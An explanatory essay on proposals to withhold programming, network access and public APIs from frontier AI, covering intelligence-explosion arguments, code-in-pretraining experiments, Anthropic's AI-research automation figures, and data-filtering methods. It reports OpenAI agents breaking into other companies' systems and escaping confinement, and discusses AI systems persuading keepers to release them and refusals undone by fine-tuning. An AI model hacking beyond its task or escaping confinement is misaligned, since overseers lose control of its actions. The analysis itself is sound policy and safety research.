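# Proposals to withhold programming, network access and public APIs from frontier AI

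## Three prohibitions and the dangers they were meant to prevent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some proposals to restrict these models say that developers should not teach them to write computer programs, give them access to outside networks, or let the general public connect its own software to them. Each restriction is meant to prevent a particular kind of harm, but it also removes something that makes the models useful.

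Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, put the three together in the spring of 2023. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an opinion article that TIME published on 25 April, summed up what he called the "conventional past wisdom" on avoiding an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. He wrote it as a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI and gave a reason for each entry:

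- Don't teach it to code, because coding makes recursive self-improvement easier. Recursive self-improvement is the same runaway process under its technical name.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and nothing about how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API, so that bad actors cannot use it within their own code. An API is an interface through which other software can send requests to a model and use its answers automatically.
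- Don't start an arms race, because a race gives everyone a reason to put speed ahead of safety.

He concluded that industry had broken all of these rules and had shown by doing so that it could not regulate itself. He did not accuse company heads of bad faith. He wrote that commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for them to hold back and that no player could pause alone, so the violation of the fourth rule largely explains why the other three were broken.

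The factual part of the verdict is easy to accept, because GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could write programs, and outside developers were building it into their own. Tegmark pointed out that people had already set it to work on self-improving AI for various purposes, including destroying humanity. But the prohibitions were advice that the companies had not taken, and "rules" is too strong a word for them. Tegmark cites no law, agreement or company policy that contained them.

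### How developers train and run a frontier model

Each prohibition would apply at a particular point in a model's life. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains that an AI system, unlike an ordinary program that follows a list of instructions, learns to perform a task without anyone spelling out how. What it learns is stored in its weights, a set of billions or trillions of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly so that the model does better on some numerical score.

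Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer gathers a large collection of text, much of it from the web and some of it program code, and cuts it into short pieces called tokens. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. Its score, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the process repeats across trillions of tokens. The model learns Python at this stage from the code in the collection, without separate programming lessons, just as it learns French from the French text.

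In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because software can grade the model's code automatically by running it against a set of tests. A developer who wanted a model that could not code would therefore have to both remove code from the pretraining data and leave programming tasks out of RL.

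A trained language model, however capable, only turns an input into an output. To open a web page, it needs a surrounding program that scans its output for a request in an agreed format, fetches the page, and adds the contents to the text the model reads next. The same arrangement lets a model run code, send email or search a database. A model that uses tools over many such steps is called an agent. Connecting a model to the internet is thus a decision about the surrounding program and the network it runs on, and does not change the model's weights.

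Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access through an API. A customer's software can send questions to those servers and act on the answers thousands of times an hour, with no person reading them. Because the customer never holds the weights, the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close the account, but it has none of these controls over someone who obtains a copy of the weights.

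A model can be exposed to the internet at several points: through a stored copy in its pretraining data, through a live connection during RL, and through a tool it uses once deployed. Tegmark's statements concern different points. The reason he gave in TIME is about what the model learns. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described the danger as letting a system go to websites, download things on its own and talk to people, which is about what the model does. The two concerns require different remedies, because a model on a computer with no network connection may still have read most of the public web, including its material on manipulation.

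The ban on network access depends on the ban on public APIs. If a developer sells access to its model through an API, any customer can write a program that fetches web pages for the model and carries out the commands it returns. The model is then effectively online, even if the developer never connected it to the internet.

### Where the advice came from

The prohibition on coding rests on an argument much older than language models. Alan Turing outlined it in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes him as expecting that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

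Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so if people built one such machine, it could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

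Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". They imply that each generation can build a better one, but not how much better or how soon. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes two units and there is no explosion. If instead the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings happen within two years, until some physical limit stops them. Tegmark's view is closer to the second case. He argued in TIME that people set the pace of research today, so taking them out of the process could shorten each doubling from years to weeks or hours, and that the laws of physics would not stop the growth until computing had reached about a quadrillion quintillion times the state of the art. This claim about speed doesn't follow from Good's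 premises and needs its own evidence.

Good also did not advocate restraint. According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote his famous paragraph tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." They also tend to omit his condition for calling it the last invention people need ever make, which was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Tegmark does quote the condition, but he borrows Good's mechanism and recommends the opposite course. Good was also wrong about the timing. In a passage reproduced in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

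Good's argument does not single out coding. It supports the first prohibition only with the added premise that software is the part of machine design a language model can carry out by itself. A model that could not program might still propose a new training method in words or equations, which engineers could then program. So the prohibition, if it worked, would slow the loop to a human pace without breaking it, because people would have to do the programming.

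How much a ban on programming would slow self-improvement depends on how self-improvement happens in practice. *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson's critical review of an earlier book by Tegmark, describes that book's opening story, in which a small team launches a system built only to program AI systems. Within five hours the system has redesigned its software four times and become superhuman at that task. Withholding programming would prevent this scenario, because it depends on a single machine rewriting itself. Eric Drexler, in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, instead expected AI research to be automated task by task across many systems, with improvement spread over the whole field and no single opaque agent at its centre. On his account, a restriction would have to cover the use of AI in AI research generally.

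By 2023 Tegmark had moved some way towards this second picture. He wrote in TIME that Good never assumed the machine would keep its architecture, and that humanity increased its information processing through printing, universities and computers, not bigger brains. He told Fridman that the systems he feared would look nothing like a large language model, and that people, or the models themselves, would create them by using present technology to make much better technology.

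The second prohibition is based on confinement, which means keeping an advanced AI in a sealed setting, a "box", where researchers can study it and it cannot act on the world. Tegmark told Fridman about a tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades. In Tegmark's retelling, critics used to call Yudkowsky foolish for worrying, because developers with a really strong AI would obviously keep it in the box and never connect it to the internet, but then the developers made chatbots. On this account, confinement was partly a reassurance that sceptics offered to people who had doubts about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others recommended such measures only as a supplement to alignment, the work of giving a system the right goals, because a more intelligent system is better at finding the flaws in its confinement.

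Tegmark told Fridman that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had argued for a while that nobody should teach an AI anything about humans, especially human psychology and how to manipulate people. Tegmark said an AI could learn all it needs to cure cancer without reading Daniel Kahneman's work on cognitive biases. He added that a system skilled at persuasion might talk its keepers into letting it out. The TIME list does not name Russell, but its phrase about not learning to manipulate people, which appears in the item on the internet, looks like the same advice.

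Russell's statements support half of this, since he did worry about manipulation. In *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (Davis, 2021), a report for The Guardian, he said that the algorithms which choose what people read and watch have great control over what enters their minds, and that they manipulate users into more predictable behaviour. His remedy, however, is different. In HIIT's *To benefit humans, the best AI is a ‘naive’ AI*, a 2022 interview, he proposed machines whose only objective is to benefit humans and which are explicitly uncertain about what that benefit is. Such a machine would be cautious and ask permission before changing things. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing him in Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, summed up the proposal as teaching AIs to learn from people what people want.

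A machine cannot learn what people want without knowing anything about people. One could try to reconcile the two positions by separating knowledge of what people prefer from knowledge of how to exploit their weaknesses, but the two overlap, since a good account of someone's fears and habits contributes to both. The advice is best treated as Tegmark's account of Russell's view, probably simplified in conversation.

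### Four dangers, three prohibitions

The reasons on Tegmark's list combine several dangers. Self-improvement means that AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems until people cannot follow. Unauthorised action means that a model does something in the world that neither its developer nor its user asked for or allowed. Misuse means that a person directs the model to do harm and it complies. Theft means that someone obtains the model by copying its weights or by distillation, which is training another model on its answers to copy its abilities. Theft is not on the TIME list, but it matters to all three entries because restrictions that a developer imposes on its own servers do not apply to a stolen copy.

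| Danger | No coding | No internet | No public API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Main target; people can still program a model's ideas | Mostly untouched; research can continue on an internal network | Stops outsiders only; the developer can still use the model |
| Unauthorised action | Partly; removes hacking, leaves persuasion | Main target; staff and internal systems stay within reach | Partly; outsiders cannot attach their own tools |
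| Misuse by people | Partly; removes malware, leaves fraud and dangerous advice | Partly; the model can still answer from what it has learned | Main target; approved users and staff remain |
| Theft | Untouched, though a stolen copy also lacks the skill | Partly; closes the remote route to the weights, leaves insiders | Partly; hinders distillation, leaves the weights exposed |

Each prohibition directly addresses one danger. None of the three is mainly meant to prevent theft of the model, so a developer worried about theft needs ordinary security, such as guarded buildings, encrypted storage and few people with access. The prohibition on programming still has an effect after a theft, because a skill the model never acquired is missing wherever the model runs, including on a thief's computer, at least until the thief trains it further. Withholding network access or a public API works only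 on the copy that the developer controls.

The cell on self-improvement and public APIs is now disputed. Withholding an API does not restrict internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who complained in June 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was using its top model for frontier AI research while threatening to sabotage others who tried to do the same. Howard would open self-improvement to everyone rather than slow it, but he argued that a company that has the best model and says the world should slow down ought to make sure its own staff cannot use that model to speed up. If self-improvement is the danger, his objection is hard to answer, because the people best placed to bring it about work at the developers and do not need a public API.

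### Banning a model and limiting one

All three prohibitions apply to a model that exists or soon will. Tegmark has also supported a ban on development, which is a different proposal. A month before his TIME article, he, Russell and Aguirre signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would have let GPT-4 keep its programming skill, tools and customers, but would have stopped the training of more powerful models even if they were denied all three.

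Aguirre, who was executive director of the institute when he signed, later argued for a more lasting measure. He would put hard caps on the computation used to train and run models, to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He calls AI that lacks the full combination "Tool AI" and would encourage it. Cutting a model off from networks lowers its autonomy, and leaving programming out of its training narrows its generality, so either could in principle keep a powerful model within what he would permit. Restricting who may use the model changes none of the three properties. Politicians have tended to ask for bans rather than limits. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and prohibit superintelligence.

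In practice, these limits differ in what an inspector would have to check. For a ban on training above some size, the inspector would count chips and computing time. For a limit on skills, the inspector would test what the finished model can do, and for a limit on connections, inspect networks and the software around the model. A limit on users would require the developer to know who its customers are and what they do with the answers.

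In 2023 Tegmark listed programming as a skill to withhold from AI, but by 2026 he wanted to forbid certain uses of it instead. After OpenAI's experimental agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, he called the episode a "canary in the coal mine" in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. He said governments should treat AI companies like restaurants and drug makers, which may not sell a product until it has met safety standards. He also wanted a red line that nobody may cross into recursive self-improvement. He said that AI was getting particularly good at writing programs and that companies were therefore pushing to have it replace their own workers and improve itself, but he did not ask anyone to take the skill away.

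Neither demand fits the July episode very well. According to Tegmark, OpenAI had launched the agent internally, so a standard that applies at release would have come too late, and the agent was working on an assigned task rather than trying to build a better model. The internet entry on his old list comes closest, but even there, by his account, the agent had hacked its way out. The red line is also imprecise. Tegmark defined full recursive self-improvement as pressing a button and coming back later to find that one model has created the next. Few would object to a rule against that, but people and models can share the work in many ways between that extreme and an engineer writing every line by hand, and he did not say where the line should fall.

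## What a model gains from learning to program

A developer that wanted to obey a ban on programming would have to choose whether to remove code from the pretraining data, leave software tasks out of RL, or let the model write code but never run it. These options remove different parts of the skill, so they prevent different harms and have different drawbacks.

### Three places to stop

Taking code out of pretraining goes furthest, because the model never learns the languages. It would also make the model a worse agent. Models call tools by writing requests full of braces, colons and paired quotation marks. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of tool use in small language models, points out that these tokens are among the most frequent in source code and rare in web prose. A model trained mostly on prose is therefore less likely to write each token of the request correctly, and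 these probabilities multiply. If it were half as likely as a code-trained model to write each of twenty such tokens, it would be about a million times less likely to write the complete request. Training on the request format alone could presumably repair much of this, but the developer would have to do that deliberately.

Leaving software tasks out of RL is a milder restriction. The model would still know programming languages from pretraining and could still complete or explain a function, but it would lack practice in working at a task until the tests pass. *CodeReasoner* (2025) gives some idea of how the training stages depend on each other. It describes training models to work out what a program does when it runs, first with worked examples and then with RL. With RL alone, the gains were "relatively modest", which the paper attributes to missing knowledge about how code executes. If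 RL mostly sharpens knowledge that earlier training supplied, a ban limited to RL would leave that knowledge in the weights, where anyone who resumed the training could build on it.

The third version leaves both kinds of training alone and withholds only permission to run code. Without that permission, a model can't run its program, read the error message and try again, so it must get everything right the first time or wait for a person to run it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, suggests that being able to run code matters a good deal. Engineers at the company used to copy snippets from a chatbot into their editors. The number of lines each engineer added to the company's software per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code itself. The models also improved over those years,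 so permission to run code can't account for the whole increase.

Withholding code execution is the easiest version to impose, but also to undo, because the model keeps its full ability to program and any customer with API access can connect it to an interpreter.

### What code does for other skills

Developers have long suspected that code in the training data teaches a model more than programming. If it does, leaving code out could also make the model worse for people who don't use it to program. Several early language models, including Google's PaLM, had code in their training data even though their developers did not intend them to write programs. Meta raised the share of code in its training data from 4.5 per cent for Llama 2 to 17 per cent for Llama 3.

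Two teams tested the suspicion in controlled experiments in 2024, using models that were small even then. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters (weights). The comparison closest to a ban used six of the smaller models, each trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens. Code made up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of the data, and ordinary text made up the rest.

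The model trained without code scored zero on writing programs. The model trained on 25 per cent code did best on reasoning in ordinary language, with a relative gain of 3.4 per cent over the one with none, which would lift a score of 50 to 51.7. Reasoning held up until code made up three-quarters of the data, then fell quickly. Factual knowledge declined from the start, by 3.4 per cent when code was a quarter of the data and by 31 per cent when it was three-quarters, presumably because code displaced text containing facts.

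The order of training also made a difference. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text scored 8.8 per cent higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone. Starting with an even mixture of code and text gave almost the same gain in reasoning, and a gain of about 4 per cent in factual knowledge. In these experiments, leaving out code lowered a model's reasoning score by between 3 and 9 per cent, which is a real loss but still leaves the model able to reason.

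*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) separated the effect of adding code from the effect of removing text, which Aryabumi and colleagues had not done. When code replaces text, a worse score may only mean that the model trained on less text. Petty and colleagues therefore trained two series of models with 374 million parameters. In one, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code rose from 0 to 90 per cent. In the other, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of text, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points. An earlier comparison had credited code with better legal and scientific reasoning, but it had not kept the amount of training data equal. Its model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the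 one without on about 26.5 billion.

Code helped with tasks whose answers have a formal structure. One task was to turn an English sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formula that marks who ate and what got eaten. The model had to do this for sentence structures it had not met in that role before. On the harder items in one version of this test, the fitted line rose by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code when code replaced text, and slightly more steeply when code was added to the text. Arithmetic also improved, most clearly with long numbers, though when code replaced text it peaked at 40 to 50 per cent code.

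More code also made models worse at rewriting active sentences as passive ones, spotting what a speaker implies, and general knowledge. Some of these declines occurred even when the amount of text stayed the same, so a loss of text can't fully explain them. Petty and colleagues conclude that code helps on balance, but their statistics don't fully support this. On multiple-choice tasks in the series where the total amount of training data was fixed, code significantly raised the best results and widened the spread between tasks, but did not significantly change the average.

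Later findings are more mixed. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) summarised earlier studies as showing that code consistently improves reasoning. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) disputes this. It repeated the general design with finer definitions of code and attributed the gains to data that lays out reasoning in a structured way, whether or not it is a program. If this is right, a developer could leave out code and recover much of the loss with worked solutions in plain language. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine training mixtures with 25, 35 or 45 per cent code and found that more code was associated with worse physical reasoning but better results on some tests of scientific and social reasoning. Every mixture contained code, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of leaving it out entirely.

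The largest model in the two 2024 experiments had 2.8 billion parameters, and frontier models are far bigger. VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks* reports that cost kept Aryabumi and colleagues from testing larger models, but that they believed the findings would hold at larger scale. The findings may hold, though the score of zero on programming might not. Petty and colleagues note that their text collection probably contained some code that the cleaning had missed, and the training data for a model trained on trillions of tokens would contain much more.

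### Programming and AI research

The case for withholding programming is strongest where a model works on its own successor. Most of that work is software, and Anthropic has published more about it than other developers. It reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

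Anthropic also repeats one test with every release. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The comparison between models is informative, but Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that the result does not mean real training runs have become 52 times faster.

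Some of the evidence goes beyond programming. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

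In September 2026 Anthropic added a broader measure, an index described in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, a report for Business Standard. The index rates research tasks on a scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas measured.

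All of these series come from Anthropic, which sells the model it is measuring. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent is too large to be noise, but an outsider can't tell how much of it reflects the way the company sorts tasks into levels.

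The figures also don't show that AI progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research employees in March, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, raised the same problem with survey evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. But it also criticised the report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI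 automates all of it.

Anthropic described the abilities and risks of Claude Opus 5 in a system card in July 2026. The company wrote that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

A model can increase the amount of code eightfold without increasing progress eightfold, because writing code is only part of research. If coding takes half of a project's time and a model makes it eight times as fast, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16, of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if the model wrote code instantly, the project would be only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports running into it when human review of code became the new bottleneck.

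The same calculation puts a limit on how much a ban could slow research. In this example, taking programming away from the model would make research 1.8 times slower. A ban would have a larger effect as models take over more of the other half of the work, since nearly all of it (running experiments, checking results) also goes through code. Choosing what to try next does not require code, and models are still weak at it. When Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. Where the researcher's choice had been good, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

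Anthropic has restricted one use of programming without removing the skill. The system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a safeguard that hands requests about frontier language-model development to an Opus model. This limits what customers can do with Fable 5, but the skill is still available to Anthropic's own staff.

### Hacking comes with the skill

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. They wrote that they "did not explicitly train" the model to do this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

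Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was rerun with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. Outsiders could not check most of the new flaws it found, because over 99 per cent were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access.

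One of the published flaws shows why hacking is hard to separate from programming. FFmpeg, software that nearly every major video service uses, divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the frame belongs to. The table holds numbers up to 65,535, and the programmers used 65,535 to mean that a block had not yet been assigned to a slice. This is harmless in a normal video, which has a handful of slices per frame, but someone can build a frame with 65,536. Numbering starts at zero, so the last slice is number 65,535, and the software treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice and writes outside its proper memory. The mistake had been exploitable for 16 years, although Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a serious attack on it. To find it, Mythos Preview had to read the code closely and work out what happens when values reach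 their limits. A good programmer does the same when reviewing a colleague's work, and Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that helped the model patch flaws also helped it exploit them.

A narrower ban that let a model program but not hack could be hard to impose. The obvious way is to leave attack exercises out of reinforcement learning, but by Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview learned to hack without explicit training of that kind. A developer could go further and filter writing about attacks out of the pretraining data. We can't tell from Anthropic's account whether that would work, because Anthropic does not claim that the model had never read such material.

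In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes that model's relative weakness at cyber offence partly to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training. Yet Anthropic rates the model as comparable at AI research to Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. So a developer can apparently limit hacking ability to some degree while research skill keeps growing. This is encouraging for people worried about misuse, but it doesn't address concerns about self-improvement.

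Permission to run code matters here too. In Anthropic's tests, the model worked inside a container, an isolated software environment with no internet connection. It read the source code, ran the program to check for possible flaws and added debugging tools as needed. Without running code, it could still have flagged the FFmpeg flaw as a possibility but could not have confirmed it, and a person would have had to sort real flaws from false alarms.

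### What users would lose

Programming is one of the main things people pay for in these models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at 4.5 per cent of all public commits (saved changes to a program) on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is kept. That is 2.6 million commits a week. Commits measure activity and can be worthless, so finished work is better evidence. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. This is a single case chosen by Anthropic, which sells Claude, but it measures errors removed rather than lines written.

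Defenders of computer systems would lose as well. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders access to the model. Under a ban on teaching models to program, those flaws might have been found later, or by attackers first.

Scientists use models for programming even in fields far from computing. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81 per cent had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20 per cent had adopted agents that write and run analyses themselves. If models lost the ability to run code, little would currently change for the other 80 per cent.

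Tegmark told Fridman that an AI could learn to cure cancer without studying human psychology. Whether it could do so without programming is less clear and depends on the task. A model can read the medical literature, suggest a mechanism, criticise a trial design or explain a diagnosis in ordinary language, and the pretraining experiments suggest that a model without code would be only slightly worse at such reasoning. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can also contribute without writing programs. Amdahl's law also supports the ban, because much of the time in medicine goes into laboratory work and clinical trials. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

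The claim is much weaker for an agent that is supposed to do research by itself. Analysing a genome or the records of a large trial means writing programs, and a model that can't write them has to pass every step to a person. Tests of scientific agents also require programming. To pass CORE-Bench, for example, a model has to reproduce a paper's findings by running the original researchers' programs on their data. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on another such test, Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 24.7 per cent for its predecessor. Agents of this kind are improving fast, so the benefits lost to a ban are growing.

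A hospital or laboratory could recover part of the loss by giving the model a fixed set of analysis programs that people have written and checked. The model could choose a program and supply the data, but could not write a new program. That would probably cover routine statistics, but it would not cover new methods, which are a large part of what people hope AI will bring to medicine.

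## How a skill can be left out of a model or removed from it

Most released models have skills that their developers don't want everyone to use. The developer trains the model on nearly everything, then trains it to refuse certain requests, and often adds classifiers, smaller programs that block dangerous questions and answers. The skill stays in the weights, so a user who finds the right wording can get round a refusal, and someone who has copied the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of text, also undoes refusals cheaply.

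A stronger way to withhold a skill is to produce a model that doesn't have it. A developer can delete documents on the subject before pretraining, or delete only the tokens that concern it. With knowledge localisation, the developer confines what the model learns about the subject to a few parameters and later erases them. Unlearning removes knowledge of the subject from a finished model. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on biology and medicine, where the worry is weapons, and much less on programming.

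### Filtering documents

A developer can filter documents by using a classifier to score how likely each one in the pretraining collection is to concern the unwanted subject, discarding those above a chosen threshold and training on the rest. Any classifier will miss some target text and flag some harmless text, and pretraining collections are so large that even small error rates affect a lot of text. Suppose a collection has 1 trillion tokens, of which 10 billion (1 per cent) are on the target subject and 990 billion are harmless. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the target tokens still leaves 100 million. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless tokens, it discards 19.8 billion of them, twice the 9.9 billion target tokens it removes. Lowering the threshold would let fewer target tokens through but discard more harmless text.

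O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons by filtering the training data. They had a language model compile a list of terms associated with the subject from about 24,000 biology documents. They kept any document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92 per cent of the training documents. A small classifier could then check whether the rest concerned the subject or only shared its vocabulary. The strictest filter skipped this check and removed them all. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

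The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores for general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

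O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers of the kind the filter had removed. They report that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles.

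But filtering failed when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because the filter had removed facts but not the ability to read. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could have looked up the abstract without the model's help. Still, a filtered model that can search the web can find much of what the filter removed, so a restriction on knowledge depends on a restriction on network access.

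Anthropic's own experiment had a weaker result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained medium-sized models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out this text lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. Filtering reduced that margin to 5.8 points, which is the 33 per cent reduction the team reports. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

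Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on test examples and still be a bad filter. Their best classifier at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they added it to the filter as a second check, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

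Some developers already filter their training data, but they say little about how. OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large laboratories could do such research but are "incredibly secretive" about their training.

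### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data, because deleting a whole document also discards its harmless text and keeping the document leaves in any dangerous sentences. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology.

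The researchers needed a classifier that could judge a token by its context, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security. To get labelled examples, they found the patterns of internal activity in an existing model that correspond to medical topics, and marked the tokens that triggered them. They used these examples to train a much smaller classifier that reads the text on both sides of a token, then ran it over the pretraining collection. In both versions of the filter, the training software did not adjust the weights to predict the medical tokens. One version left those tokens in the text as context, while the other replaced each one with a blank marker.

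The largest models trained this way scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology and no worse at subjects further from medicine. They often answered questions about health with fluent nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times as much computation a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered model's performance on the removed subject. For the largest models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, and replacing tokens gave more than 7,000. If an unfiltered model reached a certain loss on medical text after ten hours of training, a model with a slowdown of 30 would need 300 hours on the same machines, and one with a slowdown of 7,000 would need about eight years.

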